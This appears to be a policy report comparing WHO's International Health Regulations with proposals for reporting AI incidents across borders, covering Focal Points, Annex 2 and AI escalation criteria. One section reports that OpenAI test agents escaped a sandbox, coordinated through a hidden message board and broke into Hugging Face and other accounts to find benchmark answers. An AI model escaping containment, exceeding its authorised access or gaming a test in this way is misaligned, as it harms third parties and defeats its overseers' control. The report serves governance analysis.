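# The International Health Regulations and WHO's pandemic alerts as a model for AI emergencies

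## How the International Health Regulations work, and why they are compared with AI

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the binding international rules on detecting, reporting and responding to health risks that can cross borders. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, administers them. They require governments to watch for dangerous outbreaks, tell WHO about them quickly, and answer when WHO asks about a rumour. They also give one official, WHO's Director-General, the power to declare a global health emergency. According to WHO's *International Health Regulations*, the rules bind 196 countries, including all 194 WHO members. These countries are called "state parties".

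Several researchers and institutes have proposed that governments handle severe AI accidents in a similar way. In both outbreaks and AI accidents, the first people to see the trouble are few and local, and they often have reasons to keep quiet even though people far away need their warning. A government that reports an outbreak may lose tourists and export markets, and a company that reports that its software broke into another firm's computers may lose customers and face lawsuits. States have spent more than a century trying to make outbreak reporting obligatory, with documented successes and failures.

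### How the rules bind states

Most treaties bind only the states that ratify them, but the IHR bind WHO members by default. According to WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, WHO adopted them under Article 21 of its Constitution, which lets the World Health Assembly (the yearly meeting of all member states) make regulations on a few subjects, including the international spread of disease. Under Article 22, such regulations take effect for every member after due notice, except for a member that rejects them or enters a reservation in time. This largely explains why nearly every country is a state party.

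Amendments follow the same process. The Assembly adopted a large set in June 2024, the Director-General notified states on 19 September 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025 (WHO, *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force*, 2025). The current text applies to 182 of the 196 states parties, and the other fourteen remain under older wording. A state that accepts the amendments but cannot change its own laws in time may declare this to the Director-General. The WHO (2024) notice gave some states until 19 March 2026 to make that declaration.

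The IHR are binding, but they contain no fines or sanctions, and WHO cannot inspect a country without its consent. The only penalty a state may face for breaking the rules is damage to its reputation and the distrust of its neighbours.

### From a list of diseases to any dangerous event

International health rules began in the nineteenth century, when governments met to agree on quarantine against cholera. In 1951 the World Health Assembly replaced several older conventions with the International Sanitary Regulations, which covered a short, fixed list of diseases. In 1969 it revised them and renamed them the International Health Regulations. The Pan American Health Organization, WHO's regional office for the Americas, reports in *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) that the 1969 rules covered six diseases and that amendments in 1973 and 1981 reduced the list to cholera, yellow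 fever and plague.

A fixed list makes it clear which diseases countries must report, but it creates no duty to report a new one. The international rules did not require reports of HIV as it spread around the world in the 1980s, or of Ebola during its repeated outbreaks. In 1995 the Assembly called for a thorough revision, citing the growth of travel and trade and the appearance of new diseases. The work moved slowly until 2003, when SARS, a previously unknown respiratory illness, reached some thirty countries and gave the negotiators a reason to finish. The Assembly adopted the new text in May 2005, and it entered into force in June 2007. It extended the duty to report to any event that might become an international emergency, whatever its origin or source.

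Anyone drafting a reporting duty for AI faces the same choice between a list of known harms and an open-ended test. A list is easy to apply but soon goes out of date. An open-ended test can catch unexpected harms, but it also makes it easier for a reluctant reporter to decide that nothing reportable has happened.

### The chain from a hospital to a declaration

Suppose a district hospital sees a cluster of unexplained deaths. The hospital alerts the local health authority, which alerts the national ministry. Officials assess the event with a short decision chart in Annex 2 of the IHR. If the event meets the criteria, the National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO must be able to reach at any hour, notifies WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. If WHO first hears of the deaths from another source, such as a newspaper or a doctor abroad, it asks the state to confirm or deny the report, a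 step known as verification. WHO then weighs the risk, passes information to other states and offers help. If the event might amount to a global emergency, the Director-General convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts, hears its advice and the views of the affected state, and decides whether to declare one. A declaration is accompanied by temporary recommendations to all states on matters such as screening, vaccination and travel. These expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, and they are not legally binding.

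The duty to notify WHO falls on the state. The doctor who noticed the deaths has no such duty and no formal channel to WHO, so notification depends on whether the news reaches senior officials through the country's own system and whether they release it.

### What counts as an international emergency

This chain exists to detect a "public health emergency of international concern" (PHEIC). Article 1 of WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), the consolidated legal text, defines the term, and each clause of the definition matters.

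A PHEIC must first be "an extraordinary event". The IHR define an event broadly, as a manifestation of disease or an occurrence that could lead to disease, so a chemical leak or a radiological accident can count as an event as well as a viral outbreak. They do not define "extraordinary". Seasonal influenza kills many thousands of people a year but does not count as extraordinary because it is expected, whereas a handful of cases of a new disease may.

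Next, the Director-General must have "determined" that the event meets the test. No outbreak, however bad, is legally a PHEIC until the Director-General has done so.

The Director-General must find a public health risk "to other States through the international spread of disease". The disease need not have crossed a border yet, but a catastrophe that poses no risk of spreading disease to other countries falls outside the definition, however many people it kills. Drafters of AI rules would find this clause the hardest to adapt, because a harmful AI system can reach many countries at once, through a network or copies of the same software, without spreading from one country to the next as a disease does.

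Finally, the event must "potentially require a coordinated international response". The word "potentially" again means that a forecast is enough. The Director-General has to judge, usually from limited data, whether countries may need to act together. A declaration made only once the need was certain would come too late to be of much use.

The 2024 amendments added a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency, for a communicable disease that spreads widely, overwhelms health systems and disrupts societies, or threatens to do so. The Director-General declares it by the same procedure.

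### The vocabulary of AI incidents

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. An AI agent is a model given a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it carries out a long series of actions with little or no supervision.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or, on broader definitions, nearly does. Legal definitions are narrower. Under European Union guidance, an incident becomes reportable when a malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes, including death or serious harm to health, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). An AI emergency would be an incident that threatens severe harm across borders and exceeds one country's ability to respond, but governments have not agreed on an official definition.

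The closest AI equivalent of a public health laboratory is a safety or security institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. What they can say publicly depends on their governments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials in 2026 directed the American centre to stop publishing its model reviews while the administration carried out an executive order.

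### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and datasets that developers share. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the developer's version. OpenAI wanted to measure how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, so it ran them with reduced safeguards in environments it believed were cut off from the internet. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Agents that were stuck on these tasks found a way out to the internet, left one another messages on an improvised board, and went looking for the answers elsewhere, reasoning that Hugging Face might have them. They were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some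 involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model.

No human had directed the break-in, and the agents gained nothing from it. Most of them already had the answer the test required but wrongly believed they would also be scored on how they had found it.

The damage was modest. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that the intruders had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with such tests. OpenAI also found that its agents had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services.

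The warnings inside OpenAI began weeks earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI's security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board. The people leading the repair did not know what the other team had seen. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. The public health equivalent is a clinic recording the first case of an outbreak without the news reaching anyone who could have understood it.

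Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruder by itself and disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected its own agents with the attack the next day. The programmer Willison (2026), drawing on a talk OpenAI gave in August, reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was the source when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI (2026) announced its responsibility on 21 July, about eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access.

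On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published 91 pages of their own. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI commissioned the outside analysis and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July. The public therefore still relies mainly on the company's own account of the missed signals in May and the discovery on 19 and 20 July. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate and that it lost control of its agents in testing more than 80 times. The case may produce another account, but no court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues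 OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

### Which authorities knew, and what the law required

Authorities first heard of the attack from the victim, Hugging Face, whose *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a report to law enforcement agencies. In a letter to OpenAI dated 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other state attorneys general say that the FBI had the report before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

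European regulators were the next to be informed, as far as the record shows. On 31 July, European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them privately before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had just admitted that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. If the officials were right, OpenAI's message must have reached them on 20 or 21 July, between its discovery of the incident and its announcement. In Washington, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was briefed within days of that announcement, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*, though it is unclear by whom. Members of the House Homeland Security Committee were still requesting a briefing at the end of July, according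 to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*. OpenAI's posts of 21 July and 26 August mention no report to any government.

Whether OpenAI had a legal duty to tell the Commission is disputed. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). But the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, and specialists therefore doubt that it covers these incidents, the German technology site Hardwareluxx reports in *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. A Commission official, however, said the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test and affects the European market. *The EU AI Act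 Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. By mid-October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*).

American law required less. According to Jacobs in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*, California's SB 53 requires advanced AI companies to notify the state of safety incidents, including autonomous cyberattacks. The White House was drafting a framework for the most powerful models, but Axios reported in September, in *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), that it had no process for companies to publicly disclose incidents caused by unreleased models, even though an unreleased model had caused most of this incident.

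Where these duties apply, companies owe them to their regulators. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only two jurisdictions, China and the EU, had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. No treaty comparable to the IHR required the United States to notify other governments or international bodies about the agents, or to reply if they asked. A country outside the EU whose companies kept their work on Hugging Face had no more right to a warning than members of the public who read the company's website on 16 July.

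## National contact points: who must pick up the phone

Under the International Health Regulations, each country reports outbreaks to WHO through one office, its National IHR Focal Point, and WHO must keep its own offices to answer when a Focal Point calls. Governments have not agreed on a similar arrangement for AI. In July 2026, a government worried about its own networks after the attack on Hugging Face had no designated office in Washington to call.

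### What a Focal Point does

Article 4 of the IHR makes the Focal Point a national centre rather than a person, so its duties do not lapse when an official goes on leave. The office sends WHO the state's urgent messages, including notifications and replies to WHO's questions about rumours. It also passes WHO's messages to the ministries that need them and gathers what those ministries know. For example, it may need facts from the agriculture ministry about an unexplained illness among poultry workers, or from transport officials about a chemical spill in a port. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) found that 79 per cent of the offices that responded were in the health ministry, and the rest were in related ministries or national health institutes.

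Each WHO regional office has an IHR Contact Point that takes calls around the clock. Dolea (2023), a unit head in WHO's IHR secretariat, describes it as the main channel for news of events, which spreads that news inside WHO and starts the organisation's assessment and response. WHO and the states must keep their contact details current and confirm them every year. WHO shares the Focal Points' details with all states, so Focal Points can also call one another directly. Nearly three-quarters of those surveyed said they sometimes or often did.

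Governments have found it easier to name an office than to make it work. Five years after the rules took effect, all but one state party had named one, according to Hardiman (2012), in *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*.

### How well Focal Points perform

WHO's Western Pacific office, which works with 37 countries and areas, runs a yearly drill called Exercise Crystal. Staff invent an outbreak or other emergency, contact each Focal Point by e-mail and telephone, and check whether it reports the event back. Goddard, Khut and Samaan (2025), in *Exercise Crystal*, analysed the sixteen rounds held between 2008 and 2024. On average, WHO reached 99 per cent of the participating Focal Points by e-mail but only 64 per cent by telephone. It reached 8 of 28 by telephone in 2016 and 21 of 35 in 2024. An e-mail sent at night may go unread until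 morning, so the telephone figure is probably a better measure of whether Focal Points can be reached at any hour. Even that figure may overstate their availability, because on average about a fifth of those invited did not take part.

National contact points had more trouble with unfamiliar hazards. In the 2023 drill, which simulated a radiological event, 30 of 33 offices notified WHO, but only 14 supplied information for WHO to post for other countries. The 2024 drill simulated an outbreak of Oropouche virus, which insects carry, and only 20 of 35 offices notified WHO, the lowest share since 2011. Notification has improved over the whole period, as Goddard and colleagues conclude, but the 2024 result suggests that the gains depend on the scenario. An AI incident would be at least as unfamiliar to most duty officers as a radiation leak.

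A Focal Point that can be reached at any time may still lack the authority to notify WHO. Packer and colleagues invited all 196 states parties to complete an online questionnaire in October and November 2019, just before COVID-19 appeared. They received 121 replies, 105 of them complete. Almost all respondents felt competent to discuss a notifiable event with WHO. Yet more than 35 per cent said that officials in other ministries or agencies had to clear their notifications, and 41 per cent said that a lack of authority to notify affected how quickly they did so. Just over 10 per cent had no system for staying reachable at all times, the most basic IHR requirement for Focal Points. Some 28 per cent usually took 48 to 72 hours to notify WHO after deciding that an event was notifiable, although the IHR require notification within 24 hours of the assessment.

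Respondents also worried about what would follow a report. Fifty-three per cent were concerned about how WHO would use the information, 40 per cent about their country's image and 33 per cent about its tourism or trade. The true figures may well be worse, because offices chose whether to reply, officials were describing their own performance, and WHO, to which they report, had commissioned the study.

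*National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Wilson, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) combines the survey with 25 interviews to explain what clearance involves. Many Focal Points need approval from authorities outside the health sector, some of whom barely know the IHR. Other ministries check the documents for accuracy, and other departments weigh how a notification might harm the country. Staff turnover and absences add to the problem, and half of the states surveyed had no plan for training Focal Point staff. The delays described in the study come mostly from ordinary bureaucratic caution, which is harder to expose than a cover-up. The study found no evidence that countries deliberately break the rules, though officials were unlikely to admit to that in research for WHO.

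The expert committee that reviewed the IHR after COVID-19 reached the same conclusion. Packer and colleagues report that its chair told WHO's Executive Board in January 2021 that the Focal Points' "limited authority and status often lead to delays in notification". The committee urged states to give them legal authority, resources and enough seniority to deal with other ministries. The review of the 2009 influenza pandemic had already noted that Focal Points were not yet a timely source of early information, and the review of the West African Ebola epidemic had found that many of them lacked authority.

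### The National IHR Authority

The 2024 amendments respond by adding a second role. Each state bound by them must designate or create a National IHR Authority to coordinate how the rules are carried out at home, and one body may serve as both Authority and Focal Point. WHO explained how the two roles differ in a November 2025 letter to governments, *Information regarding the amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*. The Focal Point still handles urgent communication about outbreaks. The Authority may bring ministries together, advise on laws and budgets, deal with WHO on policy and establish procedures for working with the Focal Point and decision-makers. WHO suggests giving the Authority direct access to the top of government, for example by placing it in the office of the president, the prime minister or the health minister.

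An Authority with that access could settle, before an outbreak, who must approve a notification, but nothing obliges it to. The amendments require states to adjust their laws where necessary so that both bodies can function. They do not give the Focal Point a right to notify WHO without clearance, and a government could comply by naming its overstretched Focal Point as the Authority. *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis in BMJ Global Health that described the Authorities as potentially transformative, but according to the review, reporting will still depend on political will. The drills and the survey predate the change, so they cannot show whether the Authorities will improve reporting. Some states had until 19 September 2026 to finish adapting their laws.

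### Who could do this job for AI

A government that wanted an AI contact point could give the job to its AI safety institute, its AI regulator, its cybersecurity agency or its foreign ministry. The experience of the health offices suggests checking whether each candidate can require a developer to answer questions, warn another country without waiting for a minister's approval, and respond at any hour.

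The EU's AI Office has the most power over developers. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models, and Article 101 lets it fine those that refuse up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Safety institutes mostly depend on consent. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has no statutory powers and tests models by agreement with the companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that almost none of their evaluation bodies has the power to act on its own findings. EU cyber law gives national agencies power over operators of essential services such as electricity grids and cloud hosting, so it covers an AI company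 only if the company also runs such a service. Foreign ministries have no power over developers.

Cyber agencies can contact foreign governments most easily. Their technical teams routinely exchange warnings about malicious software with foreign counterparts, although naming the state behind an attack usually remains a political decision. Safety institutes have much less freedom. After officials told the American centre to stop publishing its model reviews, its staff would be unlikely to call another government on their own initiative. The AI Office faces a legal limit, since Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with a foreign regulator only under a confidentiality arrangement. A foreign ministry can contact other governments whenever it chooses, but placing the contact point there would subject every message to political review.

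Cyber agencies are also the best equipped to answer calls at night. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires member states to maintain incident response teams that people can contact at all times. Article 35 of the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime is closer to the health model because it requires each party to run a contact point 24 hours a day, seven days a week, to help foreign investigators with urgent requests such as preserving electronic evidence. Many foreign ministries keep duty officers. The AI Act does not require the AI Office to be reachable at all times, and safety institutes began as research and testing bodies rather than emergency desks.

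Safety institutes can also cause incidents through their own work. Schwab and colleagues note that Britain's institute recorded nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. An institute serving as the national contact point would sometimes have to report incidents it had caused.

No candidate passes all three tests, so the most workable design is probably two bodies modelled on the health regime. A cyber agency's duty desk would act as the Focal Point, and a regulator with power over developers would act as the Authority. Agreed rules would set out what the desk may say before a minister is consulted. The two bodies would have to share what they know quickly, which OpenAI's teams failed to do in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

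The United States and China would need such a pair most, because companies there build most of the leading models. But in the United States, California's SB 53 currently sends companies' reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which does not conduct foreign relations. Contact points in other countries would mainly receive warnings and report attacks on their own networks.

### What exists now

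The closest equivalent in AI to a standing network of national offices is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Nine countries and the EU founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and China was not among them. Its members work together on methods for testing models but have no duty to warn one another of incidents.

National arrangements are also limited. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using public information available by the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Cross-border information exchange and joint exercises were among the clearest gaps. Without exercises, a government may not find out that a listed telephone number does not work.

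### The US–China incident channel

The most prominent plan for an AI contact line is between the United States and China. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, both governments said they would set up a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match except that the White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

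Neither announcement named the offices that would run the line. Before the leaders' May summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, Chinese vice finance minister Liao Min took part in discussions on a channel, and Washington was waiting for Beijing to designate a counterpart, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*. The National Security Council and the State Department had led earlier AI talks for the United States (Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). A finance minister whom the president listens to could do the work of an Authority, but the Focal Point's work needs a duty desk staffed by someone who can get an answer from OpenAI at night.

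The two governments have not said publicly what would count as an incident either. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The same article cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents entering sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and asks how one government would assure the other that it was not attacking. Focal Points rarely face that problem, because few governments suspect a neighbour of sending an outbreak on purpose. They also report to WHO, which can compare one state's account with others, while each side of a bilateral line would have only the other's account. Third countries would gain nothing directly. Australia, for example, is not a party to the channel, although OpenAI has acknowledged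 that its agents also broke into an Australian government data portal.

Several proposals would give the line more substance. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, in the newsletter logogram, describes work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, on a light but formal mechanism for notifying incidents. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren and published by the same institute, proposes a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. It argues that such talks last when they are regular and narrow in scope and both sides see some use in attending. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* focuses on domestic institutions. It argues that the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process"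 unless each country has agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action.

By late November 2026 the two countries had committed to the line but not yet opened it. Bessent said in a speech reported on 11 November that they "are establishing" it so that either could promptly warn the other, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI risks, but the Chinese state newspaper Global Times does not mention the line in its account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said that the presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's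 *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The presidents were next due to meet in December at the G20 summit in Miami (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

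## Deciding which events must be reported

The United States and China have promised to tell each other about AI incidents without defining "incident". For outbreaks, the International Health Regulations (IHR) include a decision chart, Annex 2, that officials use to work out whether they must notify WHO. The closest AI equivalent is a set of eight tests that researchers proposed in April 2026.

### Why a list of diseases failed

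The old list covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so it left out new infections. It also worked badly for the listed diseases, because governments knew that reporting an outbreak could hurt their trade. After Peru reported a cholera epidemic in 1991, several countries restricted imports of Peruvian food, and Peru lost hundreds of millions of dollars in trade. Some governments have since reported probable cholera outbreaks as "acute watery diarrhoea".

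The 2005 text replaced the list with what officials call an all-hazards approach. A government may have to report contaminated baby milk as well as an infection, whether the cause was natural, accidental or deliberate. It may also have to report an event whose cause is unknown. If twenty people in one town die of something doctors cannot identify, the ministry has to judge the event by the facts it can observe.

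The hazard must still threaten health. If an AI system failed in a hospital and patients died, the health ministry might have to notify WHO of the deaths. A break-in by AI agents that made nobody ill would fall outside the IHR, even if it reached many countries.

### The Annex 2 chart

An official first checks whether the event involves smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, or SARS. The state must notify WHO of even a single case of any of these four diseases, such as one farm worker who catches a strain of bird flu new to humans.

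Countries must always assess events involving certain other diseases, but they don't always have to report them. These diseases include cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola, Lassa, Marburg and West Nile fever, along with diseases of special concern to a country or region, such as dengue. They can all spread between countries, but some occur every year in parts of the world. Ten cholera cases may be routine in one country and alarming in another that has not had cholera for decades.

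The chart also covers any other event of potential international concern, including events "of unknown causes or sources" (as quoted by Bahrain's Ministry of Health). The first pneumonia cases in Wuhan in December 2019 fell into this category because nobody had yet identified the virus.

For everything except the four diseases that states must always notify, officials then answer four questions. Annex 2 gives examples to help them:

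- Is the public health impact of the event serious? Officials consider whether the number of cases or deaths is large for the place, time and population, whether the event could have a high impact later, and whether the country needs outside help.
- Is the event unusual or unexpected? It may be if nobody knows the cause, if the disease appears in the wrong place or season, or if the country had previously eliminated it.
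- Is there a significant risk of international spread? Linked cases abroad suggest that there is, and so does an infected traveller.
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade? Officials look at how other countries reacted to similar events, whether an exported product may be the source, and whether foreign officials or journalists are already asking about it.

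A state that answers yes to any two questions must notify WHO. Otherwise it need not report yet, but it should reassess the event when it learns more.

The question about restrictions concerns how other governments may react, which can have little to do with the danger. It belongs in the list because a rumour of plague can lead governments to close borders even if the outbreak is small, and WHO can calm them only if it has the facts. Annex 2 gives no numerical threshold for any of the questions, so it does not state how many deaths are serious or what probability of spread is significant. A threshold suitable for radiation sickness would be useless for influenza, so the drafters left officials to interpret the words.

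Annex 1 of the IHR gives national authorities 48 hours to assess reports of urgent events, and the 24 hours for notifying WHO begin only after that. A state can therefore notify WHO up to three days after its national authorities hear of an event and still comply. Neither deadline covers the time it takes for a report to get from a clinic to the national authorities. A state that lacks the information to answer the four questions in Annex 2 may consult WHO without formally notifying it.

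After notifying WHO of an event, a state must keep it informed. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* lists what the state should send where possible: case definitions, laboratory results, the source and type of risk, the numbers of cases and deaths, conditions that affect the spread, and the health measures taken. The state should also report any difficulties and the support it needs.

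### How consistently officials apply the chart

The IHR and the resolution that adopted them require regular checks on how Annex 2 works, and researchers carried out the first evaluations in 2009 and 2010, according to WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*. A University of Ottawa team studied whether Focal Points knew the chart and whether they found it useful. A University of Geneva survey tested whether different officials, given the same facts, would reach the same decision.

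Haustein and colleagues' *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011) reports the results of the Geneva survey. The researchers sent ten invented events to Focal Points around the world, and about three-quarters replied. Median agreement was 80 per cent on the six clear emergencies, which most officials would have notified. On the four borderline events it was only 55 per cent, almost an even split, since agreement on a yes-or-no question is always at least half.

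Consistent decisions can still be wrong, so the researchers also asked an expert panel which events deserved notification. Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, give the survey's sensitivity as 80 per cent, meaning that officials would report 80 per cent of the events that deserved notification. They give its specificity as 50 per cent, meaning that officials would correctly not report half of the other events. They point out that these figures are based on only five and four events respectively, too few to judge the chart.

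Their own study used real outbreaks from a published list of 335 emerging-disease events. They worked back from the most recent until they reached 160, the sample size they had calculated they needed. One investigator applied Annex 2 to each event using the information in the published references. Three experts who had no part in those decisions then agreed on whether each event had truly been of international concern.

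The chart had a sensitivity of 95.6 per cent and a specificity of 38 per cent. Only 35.5 per cent of the events the investigator would have notified were truly of international concern. Of 100 events assessed, the investigator would have reported about 71, of which about 25 were truly of international concern, and missed one that was. Edelstein and colleagues considered this acceptable as long as WHO received few notifications. They suggested more precise criteria for "serious" and "unusual" and better training for officials, but warned against making the chart too rigid for new diseases.

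The study probably overstates how well the chart works. The investigator used published accounts, often written after the facts had become clear, and needed nobody's permission to report. A Focal Point has incomplete information and may have to persuade a minister. The sample also contained only infections, so we can learn little from it about chemical or radiological events.

False alarms do little harm under the IHR, because a notification goes to WHO and does not automatically become public. Missing the start of an Ebola epidemic does far more harm, so it makes sense to report too much. Over-reporting is harder to justify when emergencies are rarer. If only one event in 100 mattered, a chart with the same error rates would produce about 62 notifications for every 100 events, and 61 of them would be false alarms. An office that received many such reports each week would soon stop reading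 them carefully.

AI companies already face a similar problem inside their own systems. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, warn that people have to check the alerts from automated monitors, and that balancing sensitivity against this workload may become harder as companies' systems grow. Monitors also miss incidents. The paper cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

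### Eight tests for AI incidents

The fullest AI counterpart to Annex 2 is a flowchart in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work with Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, a policy institute. They based the flowchart on a study of AI laws and the reporting rules for disease, nuclear accidents, aviation, finance and cybersecurity.

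The flowchart has three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means that governments should mobilise internationally because harm has reached several countries, stopping it requires action abroad, or permanent damage in one country affects others. "Alert" means sharing information or offering help, for example when a country lacks the expertise to investigate. In all other cases, the assessor discards the incident as an international matter.

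An assessor first judges whether AI helped cause the incident and how certain that is. If the evidence is unclear, the incident stays in the process while investigators gather more. The assessor then checks whether the incident is in a field the rules exclude. Some laws exempt military systems, but Gomez and colleagues propose no exemptions.

Next come three triggers, any one of which leads to immediate escalation even if nobody has confirmed harm:

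- An AI system has given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone has taken the weights of a model that could greatly help people misuse it, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained. Weights are the learned numbers that make a trained model work, and anyone who copies them can run the model.
- The developer cannot confirm that it is able to intervene in, correct or shut down an AI system or a network of agents.

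Gomez and colleagues cite as the precedent the diseases that states must always report. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado (2026) explain that these cases cannot wait because there is little time to intervene and nobody can see the whole path from the first warning to the harm. For example, a company may discover that someone has copied its model, but it cannot see what the thief does with it.

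If no trigger applies, the assessor looks for related incidents and adds their harms together. Incidents are related if they share a root cause and occur close enough in time. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same model or software component, and 60 days for a shared setting, such as companion chatbots that interact with lonely users in the same way. It is 90 days when different models independently show the same harmful behaviour, because reports from several companies take longer to accumulate. EU rules for banks already do something similar, combining related computer failures over six months to determine whether together they count as major.

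The assessor then decides whether the incident caused any of ten recognised types of harm, which include physical injury, financial loss, privacy violations and damage to democratic norms. They rate the harm on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. A rating of Level 4 ("severe") or Level 5 in any one category is enough to escalate the incident.

The assessor also escalates a less severe incident if harm is confirmed in two countries. If harm is still spreading across a border, the assessor escalates when stopping it requires action in another country or when the harm is irreversible, and otherwise issues an alert. Permanent damage in one country leads to escalation if it affects others, as when an accident corrupts financial records that foreign markets depend on. A near miss leads to an alert if it could have caused severe harm and other developers' systems might have the same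 weakness.

The order of the tests matters more here than in Annex 2, because one answer can settle an AI case, whereas a health official needs two yes answers. This makes the AI version quicker to use in an obvious emergency, but it also means that a single misjudgement can decide the outcome.

### How the tests performed on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied the flowchart to ten real incidents and varied the facts to see when the outcome would change. Five of the incidents qualified for escalation. In one, state-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to speed up attacks on critical infrastructure in several countries. In another, xAI's Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent, some of them children, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The other three were psychological harm among chatbot users, an influence campaign linked to Russian military intelligence,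 and the Pravda network's effort to fill the internet with propaganda for AI models to absorb in training.

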